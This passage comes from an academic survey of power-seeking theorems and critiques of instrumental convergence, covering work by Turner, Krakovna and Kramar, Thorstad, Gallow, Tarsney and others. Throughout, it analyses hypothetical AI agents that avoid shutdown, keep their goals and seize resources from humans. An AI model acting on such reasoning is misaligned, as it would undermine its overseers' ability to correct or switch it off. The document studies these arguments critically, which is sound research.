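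Shutdown requires a separate theorem. The agent can enter the shutdown state immediately but has to pass through an entrance to settle in a room, so the path to shutdown has no exact copy in either room. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by considering an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, for which the entrance no longer matters. They prove that such an agent tends not to settle in any particular state if it could settle in others. Since it cannot leave a shutdown state, it tends to avoid shutdown. In his simplified restatement, Thorstad says that shutdown loses to both rooms at any discount rate, which is more than Turner and colleagues prove.

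The same theorem applies when a ghost is about to catch the player in the video game Pac-Man. If the player dies, the only outcome is a "game over" screen, but surviving leaves thousands of possible endings. Most reward functions therefore make it best to survive, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

Turner and colleagues also show that seeking power isn't always optimal. In one example, the agent can move to a state with a power of 3/4 or one with a power of 2/3. The more powerful state gives access to three end states and the other to only two of those three, but the agent takes longer to reach those two if it goes through the more powerful state. If rewards are drawn independently from one distribution, moving to the more powerful state is optimal only a third of the time. Power is an average over goals, so a state that is much better for a few goals can have more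 power even if another state is better for most goals.

Keeping options open can also be harmless. A robot crossing a room with a vase in it will tend not to break the vase straight away, because a broken vase leaves it with fewer possible futures. Turner and colleagues only conjecture the alarming claim, that powerful agents would take resources from everyone else. They expect it to hold for patient agents, but write that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power in their sense leads an agent to disempower others.

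### Taking resources from a place the agent doesn't care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) had already proved a result about resources in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, using a different model, which divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent allocates its resources among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on the resources it puts there. Resources can include technology as well as energy and matter. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each region. It is *indifferent* to a region if it values all of that region's final states equally.

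The proof relies on what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a plan for one region that eventually returns any resources it ties up and produces new ones. Suppose the furniture workshop system is indifferent to a nearby meadow. Covering the meadow with solar panels takes 10 units of energy, which the panels later return along with 30 more. If the system's other plans leave 10 units idle in the meantime, building the panels can't reduce the number of chairs it makes. If the extra 30 units would power more machines, building the panels lets it make more chairs. The calculation doesn't include the panels' effects on anyone who was using the meadow.

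An agent that can use more resources therefore won't leave humans alone just because it has no interest in them. It needs a reason to spare the region they live in, such as valuing the state of that region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that even this may not be enough. The agent in their model will trade, but only while trading gains it more than taking what it wants by force or other means.

They describe their theorems as mathematically easy, and say that these support Omohundro's and Bostrom's intuitions only as far as such simple models apply to reality. For a bid for control, the most important simplification is that the agent knows what each plan will produce. A plan to seize a power station might end with the owners switching the system off, in which case the agent would permanently lose a great deal and the plan wouldn't be a "cheap lunch". The model shows why an indifferent agent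 would take resources that are safe to take, but not whether human resources are safe to take.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner and colleagues admit that real AI systems are rarely optimal at anything complicated. In an appendix, they also point out that assuming optimal behaviour has an odd consequence. Some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They suggest measuring power by the best policy an agent knows. In their example there are five possible end states, two of them very hard to find. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2. Without moving anywhere, it can raise this to 3/4 by learning the way to three of the end states, and to 5/6 by learning the way to all five.

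*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the assumption of optimality with *retargetability*, which means that changing a system's settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. The settings might be a reward function, a utility function or just a number that someone types in.

They illustrate it with a Pac-Man who can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple. Suppose his utilities for these are 10, 5 and 0, so he prefers to die. If death's utility is swapped with the cherry's, he chooses the cherry, and if it is swapped with the apple's, he chooses the apple. Of the six permutations, two favour death and four favour survival. In general, suppose each setting under which a system chooses outcome set A can be matched with *n* permuted settings under which it chooses B, and no permuted setting is matched with more than one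 A-setting. Then at least *n* times as many settings lead to B as to A. The result covers perfect maximisers and systems that choose their outcome at random, but not a system that picks death whatever its settings.

Turner and Tadepalli apply this to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which an explorer collects treasure in a temple full of traps. There are far more possible screens outside the first room than inside it. If a system could reach any screen and wanted to end the game on a particular one, it would have to leave the room under most reward functions. But DQN, an early learning algorithm, explored too poorly to get out, so no change to its rewards could send it elsewhere. An algorithm that explored well enough to reach three more rooms could be redirected from a key in the first room to a sword outside by swapping the rewards for the two objects. Turner and Tadepalli speculate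 that more impressive algorithms will generally be easier to redirect, and so will have stronger tendencies of this kind. On this view, the harmlessness of weak systems is weak evidence about strong ones, because a system that can't work out how to prevent its own shutdown will accept shutdown whatever its goal.

The direction of the tendency depends on whether rewards are permuted across actions or across outcomes. At the start of the game, the explorer can go down a ladder or take one of four other actions. If the system chooses by the reward attached to each action, at least four times as many reward functions favour one of the other actions as favour the ladder. If it chooses by the reward attached to later outcomes, and the explorer will die unless it takes the ladder, most reward functions favour the ladder. Predicting that the system will keep the explorer alive therefore requires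 assuming that its goals concern outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider such systems both more useful and more worrying.

Turner has since criticised the 2021 paper for treating reward as though a trained agent were trying to maximise it. In reinforcement learning, reward is a signal that changes a network during training. Turner and Tadepalli note that reward affects how the network will behave in new situations but doesn't ensure that the network will pursue reward there. Turner also came to regard optimal policies as a misleading way to think about alignment, though he remained proud of the paper within its scope. He thinks the retargetability results apply better to realistic agents.

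In a 2024 essay, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner said there was no good evidence or argument that future language models would pose an existential risk without anyone prompting them towards a large-scale task. He was more concerned about people turning such models into agents and giving them large projects, and about governments misusing them. This is compatible with his theorems, because a model told to complete a large project has, at least temporarily, the sort of goal about outcomes that the theorems require.

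Training doesn't produce goals at random, so a count over all possible reward functions includes many that training would have ruled out. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) count only the goals that fit what the agent did in training, which they call *training-compatible* goals. Their example is an agent that learned to play CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the end. Getting the coin and reaching the end were both goals that fit this training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

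Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or carry on. Permuting the rewards of states that the agent never visited in training doesn't change its behaviour in training, so every permuted goal is still training-compatible. If shutdown is best under one of these goals, its reward must be higher than that of any state the agent could keep returning to, or the agent would do better by returning to that state. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those states makes carrying on the better choice, because the agent can now get the higher reward repeatedly.

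If there are *n* such states, each goal that favours shutdown has *n* counterparts that favour carrying on. At least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the training-compatible goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or 90 per cent when *n* is 9. The swap works for more states when the agent is more patient, which raises this minimum.

Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions: the agent learns a goal, training picks that goal at random from the compatible ones, there are finitely many states and actions, the discount rate is high, no reward is negative, and the agent cannot return from the new situation to any state it knew in training. Excluding negative rewards matters because an agent that received a penalty in every state might prefer shutdown as a way to end the penalties. Unlike the model of Turner and colleagues, theirs gives the reward for shutdown only once, which makes shutdown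 less attractive from the start.

### Does avoiding shutdown lead to disempowering humanity?

Thorstad raises three objections to the 2021 theorems, and thinks many of his remarks also apply to the theorems that followed. He calls the first *premise shifting*. To support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, a theorem would have to show that many agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Turner and colleagues show that many agents would avoid shutdown. That helps explain why we might fail to stop a system that was already trying to take over, but it doesn't show that any system would try.

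Taking everything may not be the best way to keep options open. Thorstad notes that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued that disempowering humans could close some options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Tarsney accepts that power is instrumentally convergent, but thinks this may predict little about an agent's behaviour unless the agent could gain near-absolute power. In the theorems, "power" means being well placed to achieve one's goals, so showing that an agent would seek power doesn't show that it would try to take everything. An agent could seek power in this sense in order to save the whales.

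The objection succeeds against any attempt to derive a catastrophe from the theorems alone. It is weaker against the claim that agents would make *some* bid for control. A system that blocks its owners' attempt to switch it off has taken authority they didn't give it, even if it wants nothing else. But in the examples, the agent can simply decline shutdown, and nobody tries to force it or punishes it for refusing. A system that had to fight its owners to stay on might decide that the fight wasn't worth the risk, whatever it thought of shutdown.

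Of the other theorems, only Benson-Tilsen and Soares's answer much of this objection. They are directly about taking resources, and an indifferent agent in their model has no reason to stop at any particular amount as long as more would help. But they still assume that the agent is indifferent and that taking resources is safe. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is again about shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli's could apply to taking control if that opened up a larger set of outcomes, but whether it would is part of what Gallow disputes.

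### Dreamland

Thorstad calls his next objection *threat durability*. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two states in Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, and by the same theorems most reward functions now favour going there.

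In the corridor example, which had one shutdown state and three chairs, shutdown was best in one case in four. If 97 Dreamland states replace the single shutdown state, a patient agent's best end state is in Dreamland in 97 cases out of 100.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two bad options. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then designers can easily remove the danger by providing a Dreamland. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states of Dreamland are much alike and value them about equally. He has some sympathy with this reply, but it also undermines the original argument. If 97 sheep-counting states are no more tempting than one shutdown state, the number of states in a region is a poor guide to how attractive the region is.

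The second option is clearly right, and a defender can use it. A paperclip maximiser wouldn't enter Dreamland, because there are no paperclips there. The options that survival leaves open in the real world differ in ways that matter for many goals, such as how many paperclips get made or how many patients recover. But this defence no longer depends on counting states. It returns to the informal argument that survival gives an agent access to things it might want, which the theorem doesn't make any more certain.

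Turner and Tadepalli's version is open to the same objection, because their *n*-fold majorities give Dreamland a larger advantage as it grows. In Krakovna and Kramar's setting, the states of Dreamland would be among those the agent could keep revisiting, so an agent that refused shutdown and went to Dreamland would still fit their theorem. The resource model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares avoids the problem, because it describes what an agent with a given utility function would do and doesn't rely on counting permutations. An agent that wanted chairs would have no use for Dreamland, and neither would a paperclip maximiser. Thorstad has other objections to that model, and included it among the targets of an earlier working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, which raises five challenges to theorems of this kind.

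### Would a slightly different system have wanted something else?

The remaining objection is that permutations are *motivationally inert*, meaning that they don't affect what an agent chooses. Thorstad imagines an agent in the two-room world that values shutdown at 3, each of the two further states in the left-hand room at 2, each of the two in the right-hand room at 1 and everything else at 0. The agent will shut down because it acts on the values it has, even though it would do something else under many permutations of them.

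Thorstad considers what he takes to be the most natural reply, that the agent was lucky. Slightly different training could easily have given it one of the permuted goals, so if we train many agents, many of them will avoid shutdown. He answers that he himself values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers gives a man who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been that man. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more permutations that favour a crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

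Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They say that counting permutations gives each one equal weight, although some may be more likely in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but counting permutations can't establish how hard the designers' task is.

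Krakovna and Kramar have a better answer, because they permute only the rewards that training left undetermined. In the example of the old lady, upbringing rules out the swapped values, so they aren't training-compatible and aren't counted. The remaining permutations are goals that fit the training data equally well. This can matter in practice, as in CoinRun, where the agent learned a goal its designers hadn't intended.

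But their answer still relies on training picking at random among the compatible goals, and CoinRun is evidence against that. Vast numbers of reward functions fit the agent's training, including ones that would send it to an arbitrary spot once the coin moved, but it ran to the end of the level, a simple continuation of what it had been doing. Similarly, someone who has learned to help old ladies in one town doesn't choose at random between helping and robbing them in the next. If learning systems generally extend what they have learned in simple ways, the proportion of compatible goals that favour avoiding shutdown may be very different from the probability that a trained system will avoid it. That probability could be lower if the system has learned to defer to people, or higher if it has learned to finish its tasks whatever gets in the way.

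The theorem also requires that the agent never entered the shutdown state during training. If developers switch a system off many times in training and reward it for allowing this, the value of shutdown can no longer be swapped with the others, and the guarantee of *n*/(*n* + 1) doesn't apply.

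## What follows when a system's goals are unknown

The theorems about artificial worlds assume that an agent collects rewards from one state after another. Two philosophers have asked what we could predict about an agent if we assumed less about what it might want. Gallow concludes in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that most of Bostrom's list doesn't follow from instrumental rationality alone. Tarsney thinks the idea that most agents would want power is partly right, and tries to say exactly which part.

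### Drawing a goal at random

Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are unknown. He represents them as a function that gives each possible world a number, which is higher the better that world satisfies Sia. A "world" here is a complete way that things might go. He grants for the sake of argument that Sia has desires at all, and that without careful design we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. The draw has to meet three conditions:

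- On average, no world satisfies Sia better than any other.
- A world is as likely to be a given amount above the average as the same amount below it.
- How well one world satisfies Sia tells us nothing about how well another would.

Gallow then asks whether Sia is more likely to choose some options than others. He counts an option as convergent if Sia would choose it with a probability above 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of options. This is a low bar, since with ten options a probability of 11 per cent is enough.

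His test concerns what Sia would do, not what would be useful for Sia to have. Thorstad credits Gallow, among others, with separating these two questions, which became Goal Pursuit and Goal Realization.

Gallow also allows Sia to care how a result comes about. If Sia's main desire is to calculate the digits of pi, it might prefer not to stop to turn humanity's atoms into something else, even if doing so would help with the calculation later. Gallow calls a decision a *grand-world* decision if no two options can lead to the same world, because each world includes a record of what Sia chose. In a *small-world* decision, different options can lead to the same world.

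Gallow proves that in a one-off choice between any two options with different expected consequences, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. Any set of desires can be reversed, so that a world five points above the average is instead five points below it. The reversed set is as likely as the original and gives Sia the opposite preference between the two options. So if Sia can either seize a power station or leave it alone, and makes no further choices afterwards, Sia is equally likely to do either.

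With three or more options, Sia can be more likely to choose some than others. Suppose one option has a certain result and each of the other two has two possible results, decided by a coin toss. If the values Sia places on the results follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), Sia will choose the certain option about 37 per cent of the time and each coin toss about 32 per cent. A coin toss's expected utility is the average of two values, which tends to be less extreme than a single value. The certain option is therefore more often the best of the three, and also more often the worst. Gallow describes this as a bias towards leaving less to chance.

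He also proves that in a one-off grand-world decision with *n* options, each option has a probability of at least 1/2<sup>*n*−1</sup>. With three options, each has a probability of at least 25 per cent, so none can exceed 50 per cent.

### Choices that lead to more choices

A bid for control would involve a series of choices, and philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should make them. A *resolute* chooser picks the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what it will do at each later stage and picks the best next step given those predictions.

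In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. Suppose there are five prizes and Sia must take the last one if it gets that far. A resolute Sia has five possible plans, each equally likely to be the best, and four of them begin with waiting. A sophisticated Sia compares today's prize with the best of the other four, and today's is better only one time in five. In both cases Sia waits with probability 4/5. Gallow concludes that, other things being equal, Sia will favour choices that allow more choices later.

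Gallow finds a similar bias towards Sia keeping its desires. Suppose Sia will have to choose between *a* and *b*, and can first change its desires in a way that guarantees it will choose *a*. If it keeps its present desires, it can choose whichever it now prefers. The possible results are: *a* with new desires, *a* with the old ones and *b* with the old ones. If each is equally likely to be Sia's favourite, it will keep its desires with probability two-thirds. He considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, though he doesn't claim that it holds in every decision.

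Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better reasoning, better technology or resources in Sia, his hypothetical AI. Improving its reasoning might even leave more to chance, since Sia can't foresee what a cleverer version of itself would choose. A preference for more choices isn't a preference for survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option and end the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it lives, it faces the same choice again. Gallow argues that a resolute Sia is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because more plans begin by playing.

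He also doubts that these biases would lead Sia to exterminate people. The future might be more predictable without people, but a plan to get rid of them would depend on how they responded, which is hard to predict. A world without other agents might also offer Sia fewer choices. And even if extermination were more likely than some alternatives, it might still be very unlikely. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

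### A missing action

When Gallow posted a draft online, a reader objected that none of his models included an action like acquiring resources or technology. Such an action matters because of what the agent can do afterwards, but a one-off choice isn't followed by any others. Gallow replied that he was proving results about every decision rather than describing a particular model, and that his results for one-off choices carry over to a resolute chooser's plans. Given any two plans, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one.

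The reader answered that the equal odds apply to pairs of complete plans, whereas the dispute is about how the best plan is likely to begin. In a world with a million steps, almost every optimal plan might begin by improving technology, even if no single plan that begins this way is likelier to be best than any other plan. Gallow's own prize game works this way, since its five plans are equally likely to be best but four of them start with waiting. Gallow said he didn't know what would happen in the reader's example. Opening up more plans would favour an early improvement, but the improvement might also leave more to chance, which would count against it.

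Equal odds between plans don't settle the matter. Gallow's third condition, that how much Sia likes one world is independent of how much it likes another, raises a further difficulty. Suppose Sia controls the temperature of a room. With its present equipment it can choose 19, 20 or 21 degrees, and with better equipment it could choose 10, 20 or 30. Both offer three temperatures, so if Sia's feelings about each are independent, it is no more likely to want the better equipment than to want what it has.

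But most agents that care about temperature would feel much the same about 19, 20 and 21 degrees. In effect, the present equipment offers one temperature and the better equipment offers three. Sia will have a clear reason to upgrade unless its favourite of the three is the one around 20 degrees, so it will want to upgrade about two times out of three. Dreamland was less attractive for the same reason, since most agents would value 97 ways of counting sheep little more than one.

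Gallow's results show that we can't conclude that most agents would have a use for more resources from instrumental rationality and complete ignorance of their goals, without assuming something about which outcomes an agent would find similar. They don't show that most agents would have no use for more resources. Gallow's summary is also more cautious than his abstract suggests. He says that for most items on Bostrom's list, there are decisions in which a randomly drawn Sia is no more likely to pursue them than not. Bostrom claimed only that these items help in a wide range of situations, which is compatible with many exceptions. Gallow assigns no probabilities to the decisions Sia might face, so he can't say how common the exceptions are.

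### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney includes later choices from the start, using *decision trees*. At some forks in the tree the agent chooses a branch, and at others the branch is random, with fixed probabilities. Each path ends in an outcome. A *strategy* specifies which branch the agent will take at every fork where it chooses, and this determines the probability of each outcome. Tarsney calls the resulting list of probabilities a *lottery*.

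Suppose the furniture workshop will end up making only chairs, only tables or only stools. One strategy might lead to a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of chairs and a 20 per cent chance each of tables and stools. The agent's position in the tree matters to it only because it determines the set of lotteries the agent can still bring about. Roughly, the larger this set, the more power the agent has.

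Tarsney also draws the agent's goals at random, but under different conditions. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes must leave a utility function equally likely, no utility function is ruled out in advance, and the agent is almost certain to prefer some outcomes to others. The values of different outcomes needn't be independent. A random agent maximises expected utility using a utility function drawn this way, and picks at random when options tie.

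Tarsney distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Suppose an agent can move to position A or position B, and A gives it more power. Power is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose A as B, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to choose A, and *absolutely* convergent if it chooses A with probability 1. Which of these holds depends on what "more power" means, and he considers four definitions.

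| Definition | A gives more power than B if | Strength of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | A also offers every lottery close to one of B's, in all directions | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | A would include B, with something extra, after a relabelling of B's outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | A would surround B in all directions after a relabelling of B's outcomes | Strict |

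If position A offers every lottery that position B does and some others, no agent has a reason to prefer B, because extra lotteries can't make the best available one worse. For any lottery that only A offers, some utility functions rank it above everything in B, and so do all utility functions sufficiently close to them. A random agent has some chance of having one of these, so it is more likely to choose A than B. It isn't certain to choose A, because its favourite lottery may be available in both positions.

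**Interiority.** Unless an agent is indifferent between all outcomes, A contains a lottery that the agent prefers to its favourite in B. This lottery is the same as the favourite, except that a little probability is shifted from an outcome the agent likes less to one it likes more.

Under **permuted inclusion**, A counts as more powerful than B if A contains a relabelled copy of B. A random agent is as likely to prefer B to the copy as the reverse, and adding lotteries to the copy can't make it worse. But the extra lotteries may not make the agent more likely to choose A. Suppose B gives chairs a probability of 1/2, tables 1/3 and stools 1/6. A offers a choice of two lotteries. The first gives chairs 1/3, tables 1/2 and stools 1/6, and the second gives chairs 1/6, tables 2/3 and stools 1/6. Swapping chairs and tables turns B into the first lottery, so A counts as more powerful. Yet a random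 agent is equally likely to prefer chairs to tables, and choose B, or to prefer tables, and choose A.

**Permuted interiority.** Any agent that prefers the relabelled copy of B to B itself will also prefer A to B, because A contains the copy. Some agents slightly prefer B to the copy, but a few of them still prefer A, because A also contains options around the copy that they like better than B. As a result, more agents prefer A to B than prefer B to A. But an agent that wants only stools will still choose a 90 per cent chance of stools over a wide range of lotteries in which chairs are the most likely result.

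Tarsney uses these results to support several familiar claims. A living agent could achieve roughly the same result as a dead one by doing nothing, so survival offers at least as many lotteries. Free information can't shrink the set of available lotteries, because the agent can ignore it. Money, energy and computing power may expand the set in every direction, though Tarsney admits that this claim requires more idealisation.

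Gallow thinks that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If "power" means being able to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, then of course it is worth having, but so is the ability to dance the Macarena on the same terms. Tarsney accepts that his proofs are elementary but denies that they are empty. An agent that gains from a position may give something up or take a risk to reach it, and with interiority, almost every agent would take a small enough risk. He concedes that real options rarely meet the definitions of inclusion or interiority, because nearly every choice rules something out.

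### Why there is no single scale of power

Tarsney's fifth proposition concerns pairs of positions that none of these definitions can rank. Suppose the workshop system can move to one of two positions. In the *veto* position, it can rule out one product, leaving each of the other two with a probability of 1/2. In the *boost* position, it can raise one product's probability to 3/5, leaving each of the other two with 1/5.

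An agent that values chairs and tables at 1 and stools at 0 will prefer the veto, because ruling out stools gives an expected utility of 1, while boosting chairs gives 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5. An agent that values chairs at 1 and both other products at 0 will prefer the boost, which gives 3/5, while the veto gives 1/2.

Tarsney's conditions allow a distribution in which nearly all agents are easily pleased and another in which nearly all are fussy. So no single ranking of all positions can predict what a random agent will prefer under both distributions. If we also assume that the three utilities are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, two out of three agents will prefer the veto. But not knowing an agent's goals gives us no reason to choose that distribution over one full of fussy agents.

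This limit mostly doesn't apply to *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can have whatever it likes best, so no other position can be better for it. Tarsney accepts that real agents are very unlikely to get this much power. But expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

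Suppose a third position has near-absolute power, letting the workshop system give any product a 98 per cent chance and leaving 1 per cent for each of the others. This position is worth 0.98 to the agent that wants only chairs, far more than the boost or the veto. It is worth 0.99 to the agent that is happy with chairs or tables, slightly less than the veto's 1. If utilities are evenly spread, about 98 per cent of agents prefer the third position to the veto, and all agents prefer it to the boost.

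The easily pleased agent illustrates one of Tarsney's exceptions. Most expected-utility maximisers will have reason to seek near-absolute power unless they can already expect something very good without it, or would have to sacrifice too much to get it. If AI systems have to live among many agents of similar strength, and none can hope for anything close to absolute power, we may be able to predict little about their behaviour from convergence. How much we can predict therefore depends partly on whether a system would ever have a good chance of gaining that much control, which can't be settled by a proof about goals.

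Wanting power in this sense does not always mean wanting to take it from others. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that if any one of them proposed toppings, the rest would accept. Each friend then has absolute power over the pizza. He thinks power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but he leaves open when an agent would have reason to disempower others.

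### Where Gallow and Tarsney disagree

Tarsney overstates the disagreement with Gallow by describing Gallow as denying that power is a convergent instrumental goal. Gallow also finds that random agents favour having more choices later, and Tarsney also thinks that the costs of gaining power may outweigh its benefits. Neither claims to have shown that AI will cause a catastrophe. They disagree mainly about what an agent might care about besides the results of its actions.

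Survival gives an agent more power by inclusion only if a living agent can bring about the same lottery as a dead one. Tarsney supposes it could do this by staying idle. This is impossible in a grand-world decision, because a world in which Sia dies differs from one in which it lives and does nothing, and Sia might care about the difference. Absolute power has the same problem, since a system that has seized control can't then produce a world in which it never did. Tarsney acknowledges that absolute power may be impossible if we distinguish outcomes finely enough.

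In the version of the story where the workshop system has no scruple, any 300 chairs count as the same outcome, however they were made. Tarsney's way of dividing up outcomes suits that system well, and a paperclip maximiser is similar. In the version with the scruple, 300 chairs made on stolen machines are a different outcome from 300 chairs made honestly, so taking the machines gives the system different options instead of simply giving it more.

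Tarsney answers that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it. These possibilities roughly cancel out, and agents may still be more likely than not to choose power because it is useful. The size of this tendency depends on how strong the aversion or attraction is compared with the agent's interest in results. If it is weak, the usefulness of power will usually decide the choice, but if it is strong, it will usually decide the choice itself, and the odds will be close to even, as Gallow found for one-off choices. Neither paper establishes which is true of trained AI systems, and Tarsney says explicitly that he hasn't argued that their goals will be anything like random.

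### Must capable agents maximise expected utility?

Gallow and Tarsney both assume that the agent maximises expected utility, so the argument from sure losses matters to both. Suppose a system would pay a dollar to swap a stool for a table, another to swap the table for a chair, and a third to swap the chair for a stool. After three trades it has a stool again and is three dollars poorer. Training that rewarded profit would presumably remove these preferences.

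Tarsney refers to the philosophers Adam Bales and Elliott Thornley for criticism of this argument. One gap is that the system could keep its circular preferences and refuse any trade that would bring it back to where it started with less money. Another is that training penalises only the losses that occur during training, so a system could keep an inconsistency that never caused a loss there.

An example that Gallow uses for a different purpose shows that an agent can lose a lot by maximising expected utility at every step. Sia wants only paperclips, and someone who has analysed its program can predict its choices without error. Sia will later have the chance to hand over one paperclip. If the predictor predicted that it would, Sia has already received 100 paperclips. Before making that choice, Sia can give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction.

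Suppose Sia follows *evidential decision theory*, on which it should do whatever it would be most glad to learn that it had done. If it doesn't know the prediction, it will hand over the paperclip, because doing so is evidence that it has received the 100 paperclips. If it does know, it would learn nothing new from handing over the paperclip, so it will keep it. A sophisticated Sia foresees how it would choose in each case, so it gives up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant, then hands over one more, and ends up with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9.

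A resolute Sia gives up nothing to avoid learning the prediction, hands over the single paperclip as planned and ends up with 99. Handing it over fails to maximise expected utility, because by then Sia knows the prediction and would be better off keeping the paperclip. Pressure to avoid losses could therefore favour an agent that sometimes doesn't maximise expected utility. The example also shows that a sophisticated agent may prefer to avoid even free information. Tarsney's trees exclude such cases, because the probabilities at their chance forks don't depend on the agent's strategy.

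Sia's preference for a guaranteed result over a coin toss, 37 per cent against 32, could easily disappear in an agent that only roughly maximises expected utility. The attraction of near-absolute power is more robust, because an agent doesn't need to be a perfect maximiser to see the benefit of raising its chance of getting what it wants from 60 to 98 per cent.

### What does it mean to increase the chances of a goal?

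Bostrom defines convergent instrumental goals as things that would increase the chances of an agent's achieving its final goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that an increase has to be an increase over something, and that it is surprisingly hard to say what. He considers three candidates:

- *Doing nothing.* Suppose that Artie will get a job at Princeton as long as he leaves the department alone. Doing nothing gets him the job, but it can't give him a better chance than doing nothing.
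- *Not doing this particular thing.* Suppose that an email to the head of department would guarantee him the job, and that if he didn't send it he would email the dean, which would work just as well. Emailing the head of department then doesn't raise his chances, even though it guarantees success.
- *The chances just beforehand.* Artie will probably publish regularly, so his chance of a permanent post is about 91 per cent. If he publishes only now and then, it is 75 per cent, and if he never publishes, it is 0.1 per cent. Publishing now and then would count as harming his chances, although it is far better than not publishing.

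Sharadin's solution is that an action promotes a goal only relative to some alternative. Occasional publishing promotes Artie's goal compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. He then applies this to the claim that almost any goal gives a superintelligent agent reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources.

It is plausible, but not very alarming, that an AI with almost any goal has reason to acquire a lot of resources rather than none. Sharadin compares this to saying that almost whatever Brett wants, he has reason to cook and eat people rather than eat poison. We should worry about Brett only if those are likely to be his only options. It would be alarming if an AI with almost any goal had reason to acquire a lot of resources rather than a moderate amount, but Sharadin argues that this is false for many goals. Someone who wants a stick of gum is as likely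 to get it with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle class should avoid the million.

Sharadin also considers an account on which an action promotes a goal by making the world more like what the agent wants. If an agent wants to count every grain of sand, counting one more promotes its goal, but getting a faster computer doesn't. This account gives Bostrom's argument even less support, but it is a poor guide to what a planner would do. Buying a train ticket to Paris doesn't by itself move you any closer to the city, yet it is an obvious step for someone who wants to go there. Sharadin notes that defenders of the account usually combine it with one based on probability.

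The problem of finding a baseline doesn't affect Gallow's or Tarsney's results, because expected utility theory already compares each option with the others available. The comparison with moderate resources is a more serious challenge to Bostrom, though it has less force against goals with no upper limit, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most superintelligent agents would have such goals. Drawing goals at random doesn't show this, and an argument meant to work for almost any goal can't assume it.

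Sharadin adds that even for these goals, having extreme resources is different from trying to get them. Trying to get them is usually harder than acquiring a moderate amount, and it can fail in worse ways. He says he would happily have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them. Tarsney's proofs compare positions that the agent can simply move into, so they concern the value of having power, not the difficulty of getting it.

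## Whether a system able to take control would question its goal

Nearly all the arguments so far are about how a system would pursue a fixed final goal. But people sometimes question their goals. Someone who had spent ten years counting grains of sand might stop one day and wonder why. If any system clever enough to take control would do the same, the paperclip maximiser would lose interest in paperclips before it became dangerous.

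Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, turn this thought into an objection to the standard argument for catastrophe. As they reconstruct it, the argument concludes from two premises that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that the orthogonality thesis is true. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The argument would then fail in the same way as "feathers are light, nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark", where "light" changes meaning between the premises.

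### Two kinds of intelligence

In the premise about control, "intelligence" means *general intelligence*, the broad kind that humans have and a superintelligence would have far more of. In the orthogonality thesis, it means *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. A system with only instrumental intelligence never evaluates whether its goal is worth reaching.

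Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by giving "intelligence" one meaning throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis has to hold for minds that can think about anything humans can. They see four ways such a mind might keep pursuing a bizarre goal: it can't reflect on its goals, it can but never does, it reflects on them but never revises them, or it revises them but doesn't act on the result. They find all four implausible, because humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Even someone raised to count sand could realise there are better ways to live.

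To refute the orthogonality thesis, Müller and Cannon would need to show that every generally intelligent agent would revise a bizarre goal. The human example shows only that general intelligence makes this kind of revision possible.

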